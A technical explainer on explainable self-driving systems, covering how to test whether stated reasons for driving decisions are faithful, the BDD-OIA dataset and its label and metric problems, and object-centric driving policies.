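# Explaining self-driving decisions with objects and concepts: what the methods claim and how to check them

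## What an explanation of a driving decision can claim

An explainable self-driving system produces a decision, such as a planned path or a command to brake, along with a reason that a person can read. The reason may be an object in the scene (a pedestrian, a red light), a free-form sentence, or a concept, which is a named property of the scene or the planned path ("close to cyclist"). Engineers use these reasons to find faults, while safety drivers use them to guess when they will have to take the wheel. These uses place different demands on a reason, and a good deal of confusion in the field comes from treating evidence that a reason meets one need as evidence that it meets the other.

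Suppose a self-driving car stops at a crossing where the light is red and a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb, and its display reads "stopped for the pedestrian". Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) use nearly the same scene in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* to introduce "action-inducing objects", the few things in view whose change of state should change what the car does. These include the light and the pedestrian but not a row of parked cars.

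A company that puts that display in front of a passenger or a regulator could be claiming any of five things:

- People who looked at the scene would give the same reason (agreement).
- The pedestrian is what caused the system to stop the car (faithfulness).
- The pedestrian caused the stop and also ought to have caused it (right reason).
- Someone who reads the display can better predict what the car will do (usefulness).
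- The car drives as well with the explanation as it would without.

The claim that a system decided for the right reason includes faithfulness, because the reason must have actually caused the decision. Apart from that, any of the five claims can be true while another is false. Understanding how requires some knowledge of how the system turns camera images into a decision to brake.

### From camera to brake

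*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes the traditional design as a chain of separately engineered modules. Perception turns data from cameras and lidar (laser ranging) into a description of the scene. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, the planner chooses the car's path, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake. At the crossing, perception detects a red light and a pedestrian at the kerb, prediction estimates that the pedestrian will be in the car's lane a second later, the planner chooses a path that ends at the stop line, and control applies the brake. An investigator can read what each module passes to the next. However, information is lost between modules, and engineers may tune perception to detection scores that have little bearing on planning.

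End-to-end systems replace some or all of this chain with a learned function. The term originally meant a network that mapped camera images straight to steering commands. Guan and colleagues use it for any system whose learned parts are trained towards the final driving output, and many current systems still use detected objects, maps or language internally. So a system called "end-to-end" may or may not contain a representation of a pedestrian that an explanation could refer to. The learned function, which turns what the vehicle senses into an action or a planned path, is called the driving policy. It may be the planner or contain it.

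Most driving policies learn from human driving. In behavioural cloning, the simplest version, developers record sensor data alongside the driver's actions, then adjust the network until its output matches those actions. The training signal covers only actions, so a network that stops because the light is red scores the same as one that stops because neighbouring cars are stopping, as long as the two cues occur together, which they nearly always do. Another problem is distribution shift. Once a policy drifts away from what the human would have done, it reaches situations that are rare in the recordings, and its errors compound.

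Many systems contain an object detector, a network that draws a rectangle (a bounding box) around each thing it recognises and labels it with a class such as "pedestrian". The policies in *Deep Object-Centric Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2018) give every box a relevance score and, in some versions, keep only the five highest-scoring boxes. Attention weights similarly score regions of the image. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller in which each image region *i* has a feature vector *x*ᵢ and a weight αᵢ. The weights sum to one, and the later layers receive the weighted sum Σ αᵢ*x*ᵢ.

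A region's weight sets only how much of its features goes into the sum, so a large weight doesn't show that the region was a reason for the decision. If the pedestrian's region has a weight of 0.6 and the traffic light's has 0.3, the later layers may still respond only to the light's redness. Kim and colleagues claim only that attention picks out regions that *potentially* influence the output.

They also distinguish two ways of generating a written explanation. A rationalisation justifies the behaviour afterwards. A separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, receives the video and the controller's output and produces a plausible reason. An introspective explanation draws on the controller's internal state, in their case by making the text generator focus on the parts of the video that the controller attends to. Other designs make the decision depend on the reason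 itself. In a concept bottleneck, for example, all information must pass through a layer of concept scores before the decision. Such systems are often called "inherently interpretable". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a position paper about language models that applies just as well to cars, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that this label is itself a claim, and that such systems need the same tests as explanations added later.

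### Changing one thing and running it again

An intervention means setting one variable by hand, leaving the rest alone and recording what follows. In the notation of causal inference, do(*X* = absent) means deleting *X* from the scene rather than waiting for scenes where *X* happens to be missing. A counterfactual is about how something that already happened would have gone if conditions had been different. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning for driving models, illustrates the difference with a car passing a green light. "What would change if the light turned red?" is about an intervention. "The car went through; would it still have gone through had the light been red?" is about a counterfactual because it includes the observed outcome.

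A driving policy is software, so anyone with access can compute a counterfactual by feeding it the same input with one edit, which is impossible for past events on a street. This takes little compute, but if the policy samples its plans at random, the tester also has to fix the random seed. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) states the resulting standard. For a model π and an edited input *s*′, the claim "under *s*′ the model chooses action *a*" is true exactly when *a* = π(*s*′), regardless of human opinion.

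Turning such results into a statement about reasons takes more care. A structural causal model is a set of equations, each of which determines one variable from its direct causes. The crossing needs only one equation, which gives whether the car stops as a function of the light and the pedestrian. Here are four policies that behave identically in the original scene.

| The policy stops if | Original scene | Pedestrian removed | Light turned green | Both changes |
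|---|---|---|---|---|
| the light is red | stops | stops | drives on | drives on |
| a pedestrian is stepping out | stops | drives on | stops | drives on |
| either is true | stops | stops | stops | drives on |
| both are true | stops | drives on | drives on | drives on |

The explanation "stopped for the pedestrian" is false of the policy in the top row, which would hit the pedestrian if the light were green, but true of the policy in the second row. The policy in the third row is the one we would want, but it is harder to explain. It would still stop if either the pedestrian or the red light were removed, so neither was necessary for the stop, though each was sufficient. A tester who deletes only the pedestrian therefore can't tell this policy from the dangerous one in the top row. The tester can tell them apart by turning the light green first and then deleting the pedestrian.

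Published definitions run into the same difficulty. Chembu and colleagues count an object as active if removing it would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading. They call an object dormant if it has no effect now but could acquire one within half a second by a move of its own, like a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, and a distractor if it is neither. By the letter of that definition, a driver who would stop for either the light or the pedestrian has, at our crossing, no active object in view at all. The categories are still good ones, but a null result from removing one object needs a second look whenever the scene offers two grounds for the same action. (Their labels also describe what moved the recorded car. What moves a given policy is a separate matter.)

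Researchers must also choose where to intervene. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write text about camera images and also output a driving plan. According to the paper, the output "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down" implies both that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of the slowing. Editing the text tests the first claim, and editing the image tests the second. The results can differ, because the pedestrian may well have caused the car to slow even if the sentence about the pedestrian had no effect.

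### Where the claims come apart

If the top-row policy, which responds only to red lights, had a text generator trained on human explanations, it could produce "stopped for the pedestrian" at the crossing. Agreement with human annotators would be perfect, but the explanation would not be faithful, because the policy does not respond to pedestrians. Jacovi and Goldberg use the word plausibility for how convincing an explanation is to people, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure it by how closely a model's highlights resemble those of human annotators. That resemblance is a form of agreement, and it can be high even when the stated reasons are false.

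A faithful explanation can also score badly against human labels. Suppose a policy stops because a van in the next lane has stopped, and the display reads "stopped for the van". If the annotators wrote "pedestrian", the system loses marks, even though the explanation gives engineers valuable information about the policy. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that evaluations of faithfulness should not use human-provided labels, because we need to explain a model's wrong decisions as well as its right ones. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) cites a similar definition by Camburu, which distinguishes describing how a model decided from giving the correct argument for the task.

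An explanation can also name a real cause that is a bad reason for the decision. The standard example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). A policy learns from images that include the dashboard, where an indicator lights up as soon as the driver brakes. Since the indicator is on in nearly all the frames where the human is braking, the policy reaches a low training error by learning to brake when the indicator is on. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) explains that the actual hazard causes both the braking and the lit indicator, and the imitator learns the correlation between them. At our crossing, a display that read "braking because the brake light is on" would pass every intervention test, because the car would roll into the pedestrian if the indicator were covered. These tests can't show that a brake light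 is a bad reason to brake. That requires a view of what *ought* to stop a car, which the human labels supply.

Usefulness is harder to define, partly because researchers disagree about what it proves. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust the model when punctuation is highlighted, and they do better at their task, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. Similarly, safety drivers would find a display useful if it showed neat sentences when the planner was reliable and garbled ones when it wasn't. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, tests faithfulness by whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on a slightly altered input.

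The two positions are closer than they look because they involve different kinds of prediction. A person can predict whether the model is right from a correlation alone, but predicting what it will do when one detail changes requires knowing something closer to its actual rule. Someone who trusts "stopped for the pedestrian" will expect the car to stop for the same pedestrian on a green light, and with the top-row policy that expectation is dangerously wrong. Good predictions still don't prove that the displayed reason contributed to the decision. A faithful explanation can also be useless, for instance if it is a list of forty internal scores or a correct sentence that appears after the car has stopped. Only a trial with people can show whether an explanation is useful. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes one such trial, the road tests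 of CW-Net, a concept layer in a real robotaxi.

Making a policy decide through concepts could, in theory, make it drive worse. Xu and colleagues cite the data processing theorem, by which an intermediate step can lose information about the scene but never add any. A policy whose only concepts concern pedestrians and lights may stop for both, and give correct reasons, but still hit a fallen branch. However, real networks learn from limited data, and labels for reasons give them more to learn from. Xu and colleagues found that training on reasons as well as actions improved action predictions on BDD-OIA, their dataset of street scenes. Adding an explanation to a finished policy without altering it leaves the driving unchanged, but there is less reason to think this kind of explanation is faithful than any other.

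These gaps appear in real systems. Chembu and colleagues tested 13 models, ten of them built for driving, and found no statistical correlation between how well a model answered causal questions about a scene and how well it planned the right path when the scene changed. With so few models, this is only weak evidence that the two abilities are unrelated, but it doesn't support inferring one from the other.

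### The scores that papers report

Agreement usually comes as precision, recall and F1. Say annotators watched 100 clips and marked "pedestrian" as a reason in 10. The system cites a pedestrian in 8 clips, and 6 of those are among the annotators' 10. Precision is the share of the system's citations that the annotators share, 6/8 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the annotators' cases that the system found, 6/10 = 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean:

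F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. A system that cites a pedestrian in all 100 clips has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10, and its F1 is only 0.18. Papers differ in how they average over several reasons. If they pool all the citations, good results on a common reason, such as a green light, can hide complete failure on a rare one. F1 also compares only the displayed reasons with the annotators' reasons and does not include the policy's decision.

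Driving scores come from two kinds of test. Open-loop evaluation feeds the policy recorded sensor data and compares its planned path with the path the human driver took. The plan never moves the car, so even a plan that would have driven it off the road doesn't change the next frame. Closed-loop evaluation lets the policy drive the vehicle, usually in a simulator, and gives it sensor data from each new position. Mistakes therefore affect what the policy sees next, and the evaluator can count collisions, broken traffic rules and unfinished routes.

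Guan and colleagues conclude that the distance between planned and recorded paths is limited evidence of safe driving on its own. Some tests combine simulation with recordings. *DriveE2E* (2025), for example, puts a simulated car among replayed recordings of real traffic, so the other road users are realistic but don't react to the car.

### An order of work for judging a claim

The first step is to state in one sentence which of the five claims is being made, because the evidence offered often supports a different one. For example, "Our explanations are 90% accurate" is nearly always a claim about agreement.

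The next step is to find out who wrote the labels and what those people could see. The annotators of Kim and colleagues' dataset watched dashcam video and imagined themselves as driving instructors. Kim and colleagues concede that the resulting "ground truth" is often an observer's rationalisation, and that humans cannot supply the controller's own reasons. Labels like these can support a claim that an explanation agrees with human ones, and can help in judging what should have caused the car's action.

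The next step is to check whether the system's design gives the reason a path to the action. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) separates explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation reflects how the model decides, from causal faithfulness, where the prediction also depends on the generated reasoning. Causal faithfulness requires, at a minimum, that the explanation come before the decision. Sometimes a diagram of the system is enough to show that there is no path. Manalu and colleagues left a model called OmniDrive out of their experiments because its planning head receives nothing from the reasoning text. Where a path does exist, it is still necessary to check whether the decision can bypass it. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a concept such as "passenger pickup" can be active alongside an action without being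 in the causal chain.

A path from the reason to the plan in the system's design shows only that the reason could affect the plan. The next step is to change the object, concept score or sentence, hold everything else fixed, and measure how the plan changes. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* advises marking a result inconclusive when the edit is impossible or alters several things at once, and the crossing example shows why a single deletion may not be enough. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against judging an explanation as simply "faithful or not", because every explanation simplifies and a counter-example will always turn up. Testers can instead measure how often the reason holds and in which kinds of scene.

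If the claim is about usefulness, the next step is to test the explanations with people. Participants should predict what the car will do in scenes they haven't seen, including scenes where it fails, and a comparison group should do the same without the explanations. The last step is to compare the policy's closed-loop driving with and without its explanation layer, on enough difficult scenes for a loss in performance to show.

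## Predicting the action and its reason together

The most direct way to get a reason from a driving policy is to train the policy to output one. A network that already turns an image into an action gets an extra output for each reason a person might give, and learns them all from human labels. Xu and colleagues set this pattern in 2020, and researchers still compare new systems on the dataset they built for it. Their experiments support the claim that training on reasons improves action predictions, but give very little support to the claim that the network acts *because of* the reasons it outputs.

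### Twenty-one reasons

Xu and colleagues based the idea of action-inducing objects on how people drive, focusing on the few things that could create a hazard. An "object" here is anything a vision system can recognise, including an open lane beside the car. Each action-inducing object comes with an explanation for the action it induces. Because there are few kinds of these objects, there are few explanations, so a network can select from a fixed list instead of generating sentences. This takes much less training data and makes the answers easy to score. The network can't output an explanation that isn't on the list, although developers can add unusual cases as they come up.

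Xu and colleagues built their dataset, BDD-OIA (Berkeley DeepDrive Object Induced Actions), from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 dashcam videos. They kept only clips with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles, because most driving involves long stretches with nothing to decide. This left 22,924 five-second clips, averaging 8.0 pedestrians per image, compared with 1.2 in BDD100K as a whole. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled the clips with four actions and 21 reasons. The network receives only the last frame of each clip, which gives 16,082 images for training, 2,270 for validation and 4,572 for testing.

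The four actions are moving forward, stopping or slowing down, going left, and going right. Left and right each include turns and lane changes, because the videos contained too few turns to form a separate class.

More than one action can be correct for the same image. Suppose a delivery van blocks the car's lane and the lane to the left is free. The car could stop behind the van or go round it, so the correct label is (0, 1, 1, 0), in the order forward, stop, left, right. A label that recorded only what the driver did would teach the network that the other option was wrong. Xu and colleagues tried labels of that kind, which they computed from the recording car's motion sensors. Of 11,236 training images, 6,773 came out as forward, 4,258 as stop, 111 as left and 94 as right. A network trained on them reached an F1 of only 0.133 for left and 0.261 for right, while a network trained to output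 every possible action reached 0.522 and 0.594. (The motion-sensor labels and the crowd workers' labels define different targets, so these scores are only roughly comparable.)

The labels seem to allow a choice mostly about going left or right. Annotators marked 12,491 images "move forward" and 10,432 "stop", a total of 22,923, which is one fewer than the number of clips. They probably treated the two as alternatives and marked exactly one on nearly every image. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) illustrates the labels with an image where the car may either move forward or slow down, but these counts suggest that such images are rare.

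"Reason" has a limited meaning on BDD-OIA. The labels list the actions available to the car, but the network doesn't select one, and no car acts on its output. Six of the 21 reasons, such as "solid line on the left", explain why the car can't go somewhere. The annotators also listed the actions and reasons for each image separately, without recording which reason belongs to which action.

### The network and its loss

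The network first runs Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector that Xu and colleagues trained on BDD100K and then kept fixed during later training. The detector produces a grid of features for the whole image and proposes *N* regions that may contain objects.

A global branch compresses the whole-image features from 2,048 channels to 256, on a 7 × 7 grid. The selector then attaches these global features to the features of each proposed object and scores every object so that the *N* scores sum to one. It keeps the ten highest-scoring objects. The network pools their features into a single vector, and three further layers turn it into 25 outputs, four for actions and 21 for reasons.

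Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = L_A + λL_E

L_A is the sum of the errors on the four actions, and L_E is the sum of the errors on the 21 reasons. For an output *p* between 0 and 1 and a label *y* of 0 or 1, the error is the binary cross-entropy, −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], which is small when *p* is close to *y*. The weight λ sets how much the reasons count. With λ = 0 the network learns only actions, and λ = ∞ stands for training on reasons alone.

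Both loss terms adjust the layers that the action and reason outputs share, so training on reasons could improve the predicted actions. With only the label "slow down", the model has to learn from thousands of images which of the many things in view matter. Adding the reason "traffic light" indicates which part of the image is relevant.

### What training on reasons changed

Xu and colleagues trained the same network with different values of λ. The figures are F1 scores on the test images.

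| λ | Forward | Stop | Left | Right | Actions overall | Reasons overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.783 | 0.758 | 0.419 | 0.568 | 0.675 | – |
| 0.01 | 0.819 | 0.760 | 0.504 | 0.605 | 0.696 | 0.329 |
| 0.1 | 0.784 | 0.769 | 0.562 | 0.627 | 0.709 | 0.371 |
| 1 | 0.829 | 0.781 | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.734 | 0.422 |
| ∞ | – | – | – | – | – | 0.418 |

The overall action score rises from 0.675 when the network is trained without reasons to 0.734 when reasons and actions have equal weight in training. Only λ differs between the rows, so this is good evidence that training on reasons helped this network. Xu and colleagues believed they were the first to show that explanations can improve a deep learning system.

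The gain is uneven, though. Left improves by 0.211, right by 0.066, forward by 0.046 and stop by 0.023. Xu and colleagues attribute this to rarity. They argue that a network with fewer examples is more likely to memorise incidental details of the training images, and that the reasons help prevent this. But the dataset has about as few images for right as for left, and right gained less than a third as much, so rarity can't fully explain the difference. The table also has only one number per setting, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary between training runs.

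A later attempt found a much smaller effect. In *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) varied λ in the same way on their own network. The overall action score was 0.713 with λ = 0, 0.710 with λ = 1 and 0.715 with λ = 2. The average over the four actions rose by about one point, from 0.698 to 0.709. Their network began from weights trained to label every pixel of a street scene, and their loss gave double weight to errors on the left and right actions. Either of these may have provided the benefit that the reasons provided in 2020, but this is a guess, because their experiments vary neither.

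### What an explanation score of 0.422 hides

The reason score of 0.422 is an average over images. Xu and colleagues also report an average over the 21 reasons, and it is only 0.208. Hosseini Azad and Baradaran Shokouhi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Thresholds and Domain-Specific Benchmarks for Explainable Multi-Task Classification*, write out the two calculations:

- Overall F1 = (1/*N*) Σᵢ F1(image *i*), where *N* is now the number of images. Each image gets a score for how well its predicted reasons match its labelled ones.
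- Class-averaged F1 = (1/21) Σⱼ F1(reason *j*). Each reason gets a score over the whole test set, and a reason that appears on 40 images counts as much as one that appears on 1,000.

An invented example shows how these can differ. Suppose 100 images have one labelled reason each, and 96 of them are labelled "follow traffic" or "red light". The system predicts the right reason for half of those 96 and confuses the two reasons on the other half. It predicts no reason for the remaining four images.

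| Reason | Images with this label | Named correctly | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow traffic | 48 | 24 | 0.50 |
| Red light | 48 | 24 | 0.50 |
| Rider ahead | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic sign | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The system is right on 48 images and wrong on 52, so its overall F1 is 0.48. Its class average is (0.50 + 0.50 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25. The ratio between the two scores is close to the one in the 2020 paper. If the system learned to recognise every rider and every sign, its class average would rise to 0.75 but its overall score would rise only to 0.52, so someone who read only the overall score would hardly notice that the system had stopped missing cyclists.

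To see whether the same thing happens on BDD-OIA, we need to know which reasons are rare, but the published counts conflict. The table in Xu and colleagues' paper lists 5,255 images with a rider as the obstacle and only 233 with a car, which is hard to believe of street scenes with about twelve vehicles each. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) repeats those pairings. Hosseini Azad and colleagues assign the same 21 numbers to different reasons, with 5,381 for cars, 5,255 for traffic lights and 233 for riders.

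The 2026 names are almost certainly the right ones. Xu and colleagues write that chances to turn were scarce, yet their table shows 5,064 left turns and only 838 lane changes to the left. With the 2026 names, the reasons specific to turning, such as being in a turn lane, are the rare ones, as expected if turns were scarce. The test-set counts in Hosseini Azad and Baradaran Shokouhi, 40 riders and 1,082 cars, also fit the 2026 names, although they come from the same research group. The dataset's original label file would show which names are correct.

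With these names, Hosseini Azad and colleagues' scores are much higher for common reasons than for rare ones. The twelve reasons with more than 1,500 images each have an F1 above 0.5, with an average of 0.58. The other nine have fewer than 1,000 images each, and their F1 scores are all below 0.3, with an average of 0.12. "Traffic light" scores 0.795, "rider" scores 0.114, and "other obstacles" scores zero.

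How much this matters depends on where the car will drive. Hosseini Azad and Baradaran Shokouhi labelled 958 street images from Qom, Iran, with the same 21 reasons. A rider is a labelled reason in 16.4% of these images, compared with 0.9% of BDD-OIA test images. A developer who tuned a system to the overall BDD-OIA score would have neglected one of the most common reasons to brake in Qom.

### Does the reason produce the action?

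The scores so far measure agreement with annotators. Faithfulness depends on the network's wiring and behaviour, and can be judged partly from the wiring alone. In Xu and colleagues' design, the reason outputs and the action outputs sit side by side at the end of the network, and neither feeds into the other. Deleting all 21 reason outputs from the trained network would leave its action outputs unchanged. The reasons affected the actions only during training, by shaping the features that both sets of outputs share.

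A correct reason still tells us something, because it shows that the shared features contain information about, say, the traffic light. The action outputs may or may not use that information. Let the shared features consist of two numbers: *h*₁ is 1 if the light is red, and *h*₂ is 1 if the car ahead is braking. Suppose training arrives at this solution:

- reason "traffic light" = *h*₁
- action "stop" = *h*₂

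Suppose a network predicts "stop" from the braking cars ahead and "red light" from the traffic light. When red lights and braking cars occur together, both outputs are right and the loss is zero. On an empty road with a red light, the network would correctly report the light but drive through it. The loss doesn't penalise this mismatch as such, because it compares each output only with its own label, not the reasons with the actions.

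The last row of the λ table is the most important result in the paper, although Xu and colleagues give it little attention. A network trained only on reasons reaches a reason score of 0.418, and the network trained on both actions and reasons reaches 0.422. The reasons-only network never learned to choose an action, so its 21 outputs can't be reasons for any decision. They describe the scene, such as a red light or a solid line on the left. They still score about as well on the usual measure as the full network's "explanations", so a high score can't show that a system's outputs are the reasons it acted.

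The ten boxes that the selector keeps are a more promising kind of explanation, because the network uses their features to predict the action. However, the selector also attaches global features, taken from the whole image, to every object it keeps, so a pedestrian whose box it has discarded can still influence the action through them. Xu and colleagues tested how much each source of information contributes by training reduced versions of the network.

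| Features the network uses | Stop | Left | Actions overall | Reasons overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 0.649 | 0.413 | 0.605 | 0.351 |
| Whole image only | 0.777 | 0.499 | 0.704 | 0.419 |
| Whole image and ten random objects | 0.778 | 0.499 | 0.709 | 0.413 |
| Whole image and ten selected objects | 0.781 | 0.630 | 0.734 | 0.422 |

Choosing objects at random lowers overall action F1 by only 2.5 points, and using the whole image without any objects produces nearly the same reasons as the full network. For stopping, where a pedestrian or a red light should matter most, selected objects score 0.781 and random ones 0.778. Almost all of the selector's benefit is in going left. Xu and colleagues conclude that explanations benefit mostly from the context of the whole scene.

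These results also don't show that the full network ignores its selected objects. Each row is a separately trained network, and one that never had selected objects will have learned to do without them. The full network may still rely heavily on its ten boxes. Ten random proposals will also sometimes include the important object, and an average over thousands of images could hide a few scenes in which the selected pedestrian determined the action. Only an intervention on the full network can show what it uses. The ablations do show that a good action score isn't evidence that the highlighted objects caused the action.

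Researchers have since disagreed about how much objects matter. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems*, dropped the object detector because of the ablations. They argue that high-level decisions resemble peripheral vision, where a driver notices that something blocks the left without making out its shape. They also argue that object detectors are trained to ignore lane markings and free road. In their experiments, networks restricted to detected objects had overall action scores between 0.476 and 0.542, while a plain network using the whole image scored 0.660.

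*VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. Adding objects to a whole-image network raised the overall action score from 0.705 to 0.738. The paper used a newer detector that searches for objects by name, and a mechanism that adds information from the rest of the scene to each object's representation. Adding objects evidently can help, but how much depends on the detector and on how the network combines the objects with the rest of the image.

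### Faults in the labels

A reason score is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. Hu and colleagues show a BDD-OIA image labeled "traffic light is green" in which no traffic light is visible. The image's action labels include "stop", but it has no reason label for stopping or for ruling out a left turn. They also object to correct but uninformative labels, such as "follow traffic" on a congested street.

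One possible cause of the phantom green light is that the crowd workers labelled five-second clips, while the networks receive only the last frame. A light visible early in the clip may be out of view by the end. If so, the label is correct for the clip, but a network that outputs "green light" for the last frame has relied on context, perhaps the movement of other cars, and is scored as correct for naming an object it could not detect.

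Hosseini Azad and colleagues found errors in the action labels as well. In one image, the annotators marked "turn right" as possible even though snow, a pavement and a person occupy the right-hand side. The researchers' network predicted that the turn was not possible, and this was scored as a mistake. They suggest that their scores would be significantly higher without such errors, but they show only two examples, and neither they nor Hu and colleagues estimate how common labelling errors are. Without that estimate, we can't tell what a perfect system would score on BDD-OIA.

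Even if every label were accurate, annotators would still differ over what to mention. Jing, Xia and colleagues point out in *InAction* that a fixed set of human explanations leaves out visual cues that annotators don't write down or don't agree about. A system can therefore lose marks for giving a reason that a different annotator would have accepted.

### Scores since 2020

Dong and colleagues replaced the selector with a transformer layer, which combines the features of each part of the image with those of every other part, weighted by how closely they correspond. The model still outputs actions and reasons together. The reason score rose from 0.422 to 0.525, and the action score stayed about the same, at 0.729.

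Dong and colleagues also report a class-averaged reason score of 0.644, which is almost certainly not a real threefold improvement on Xu and colleagues' 0.208. On BDD-OIA the class average is normally well below the overall score, because the rare reasons pull it down, but here it is above. One of Dong and colleagues' weakest networks has an overall reason score of 0.047 and a class average of 0.482. Figures like these would arise if the calculation also gave credit for correctly predicting that a reason is *absent*. A network that never names a rare reason is right about its absence nearly every time, so it would score close to 1 for absence and 0 for presence, and average about 0.5. The paper's formula doesn't make clear whether this happened, but the two class averages can't safely be compared.

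Hosseini Azad and colleagues compare nine systems, including concept bottlenecks but not Dong and colleagues' transformer. Their own system has the best overall reason score, 0.551, with a class average of 0.384. With λ = 2, the same network reaches 0.563 and 0.387. Hu and colleagues' network has the highest action scores. It uses images and written descriptions of the scene from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that answers questions about pictures.

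| System | Input | Actions overall | Actions, class average | Reasons overall | Reasons, class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2020 | Last frame | 0.734 | 0.718 | 0.422 | 0.208 |
| Dong and colleagues, 2021 | Last frame | 0.729 | 0.750 (doubtful) | 0.525 | 0.644 (doubtful) |
| Hu and colleagues, 2025 | Last frame and text | 0.750 | 0.738 | – | – |
| Hu and colleagues, 2025 | 15 frames and text | 0.762 | 0.748 | – | – |
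| Hosseini Azad and colleagues, 2026 | Last frame | 0.710 | 0.707 | 0.551 | 0.384 |

Small differences in this table mean little. An output counts as "yes" only above some threshold, usually 0.5. Hosseini Azad and Baradaran Shokouhi show that lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises the reason score of one of their earlier networks from 0.541 to 0.548 without further training. At a threshold of 0.9, the score drops to 0.361. Several systems in the 2026 comparison are within two points of one another.

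Between 2020 and 2026, the reason score rose by 13 points on the same kind of input, but the system with the best reason score has a slightly lower action score than the original system. If the reasons steered the actions, we might expect both scores to improve together. The systems are different networks, so this comparison alone proves nothing, but it is consistent with the predicted reasons and actions having little to do with each other.

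Hosseini Azad and colleagues recognise part of this problem, objecting that earlier systems predict reasons without using the decision those reasons are supposed to explain. In their network, the four action probabilities therefore feed into the layers that produce the reasons. This connects the two in the wrong direction for faithfulness, because the network scores the actions first and then predicts what a person would say about them. By design, its reasons are rationalisations in Kim and colleagues' sense. When the researchers replaced the network's own actions with the annotators' correct ones, the reason score rose to 0.607. The annotators' actions make the annotators' reasons easier to predict, whatever the network itself would have done.

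They also propose a stricter measure, the joint F1, which counts an action and a reason only when both are correct and form one of 33 permitted pairs. Their network scores 0.487, which they describe as making the correct decision for the correct reason in 48.73% of cases. But an average of F1 scores isn't a percentage of cases, and the measure checks only that both outputs match the annotators' lists, not that the reason led to the decision. The two-number network above would score perfectly on every image where the red light and the braking car appear together. Some permitted pairs are also strange as explanations, such as stopping because there is no lane on the left.

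Their heatmaps have a similar weakness. They highlight the parts of the image that most influenced the output, and these parts often correspond to the stated reasons, which the researchers take as a sign that the explanations are consistent. But the researchers calculate each heatmap from the action and reason outputs together, with equal weight. An area can therefore be highlighted because it influenced the reason "obstacle on the left", even if it had no influence on the action. A heatmap of the action outputs alone would have been a better check.

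Hu and colleagues' network has a closer link between what it displays and what it decides. It gives every object and every sentence its own score for each action, and then combines them:

action score = 0.8 × (average of the 16 highest object scores) + 0.2 × (highest sentence score)

The explanation consists of those 16 objects and that one sentence, so everything it shows is a term in the sum that produced the action. But before scoring, the network mixes each object's features with those of the other objects and of the whole scene, so the score next to "pedestrian" may depend partly on the traffic light behind her. Because the 21 labelled reasons don't apply to these explanations, the paper reports no F1 for them and offers only example images.

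## Driving policies built on objects

Xu and colleagues' selector passes ten boxes, along with features of the whole image, to the layers that score the actions. Other researchers have made objects the main input to the decision, and some have removed the image altogether. The less a policy relies on the whole image, the stronger the evidence its highlighted objects give about why the car stopped. But the car also becomes more dependent on its detector, because a policy that receives only a list of objects can't brake for something missing from the list.

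### Choosing what counts as an object

Wang and colleagues sort these policies by three design choices. The first is whether the policy handles pixels or discrete objects. Pixel attention may show two pedestrians walking side by side as one bright patch. A detector gives each of them a box, so the policy can treat them as two people who might do different things.

The designer then decides whether the policy should use every object (a dense representation) or only the most relevant ones (a sparse one). Using every object is more flexible, but the policy may respond to irrelevant ones, such as cars beyond a median strip. Finally, the designer chooses how to combine the objects. Adding up their weighted features gives a vector whose length doesn't depend on the number of objects, but it blends them together. Placing the features end to end, highest score first, keeps the objects separate, which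 may help when a decision depends on several of them.

The sparse policies turn a camera image into an action as follows:

1. A detector, trained beforehand, draws boxes around vehicles and pedestrians.
2. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of features. Averaging over the whole grid gives the global features *G*, and pooling the part under box *i* gives that object's features *f*ᵢ.
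3. The selector gives each object a score *w*ᵢ.
4. A softmax converts the scores into weights that sum to one: *w̄*ᵢ = exp(*w*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ).
5. The network multiplies each object's features by its weight.
6. It keeps the five objects with the highest weights and discards the others.
7. It sums or concatenates the remaining features and attaches *G*.
8. A linear layer turns the result into an action.

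Nobody labels which objects are relevant. The selector learns from the same imitation loss as the rest of the network, so it favours objects whose features help predict the driver's action, whether or not those objects caused it.

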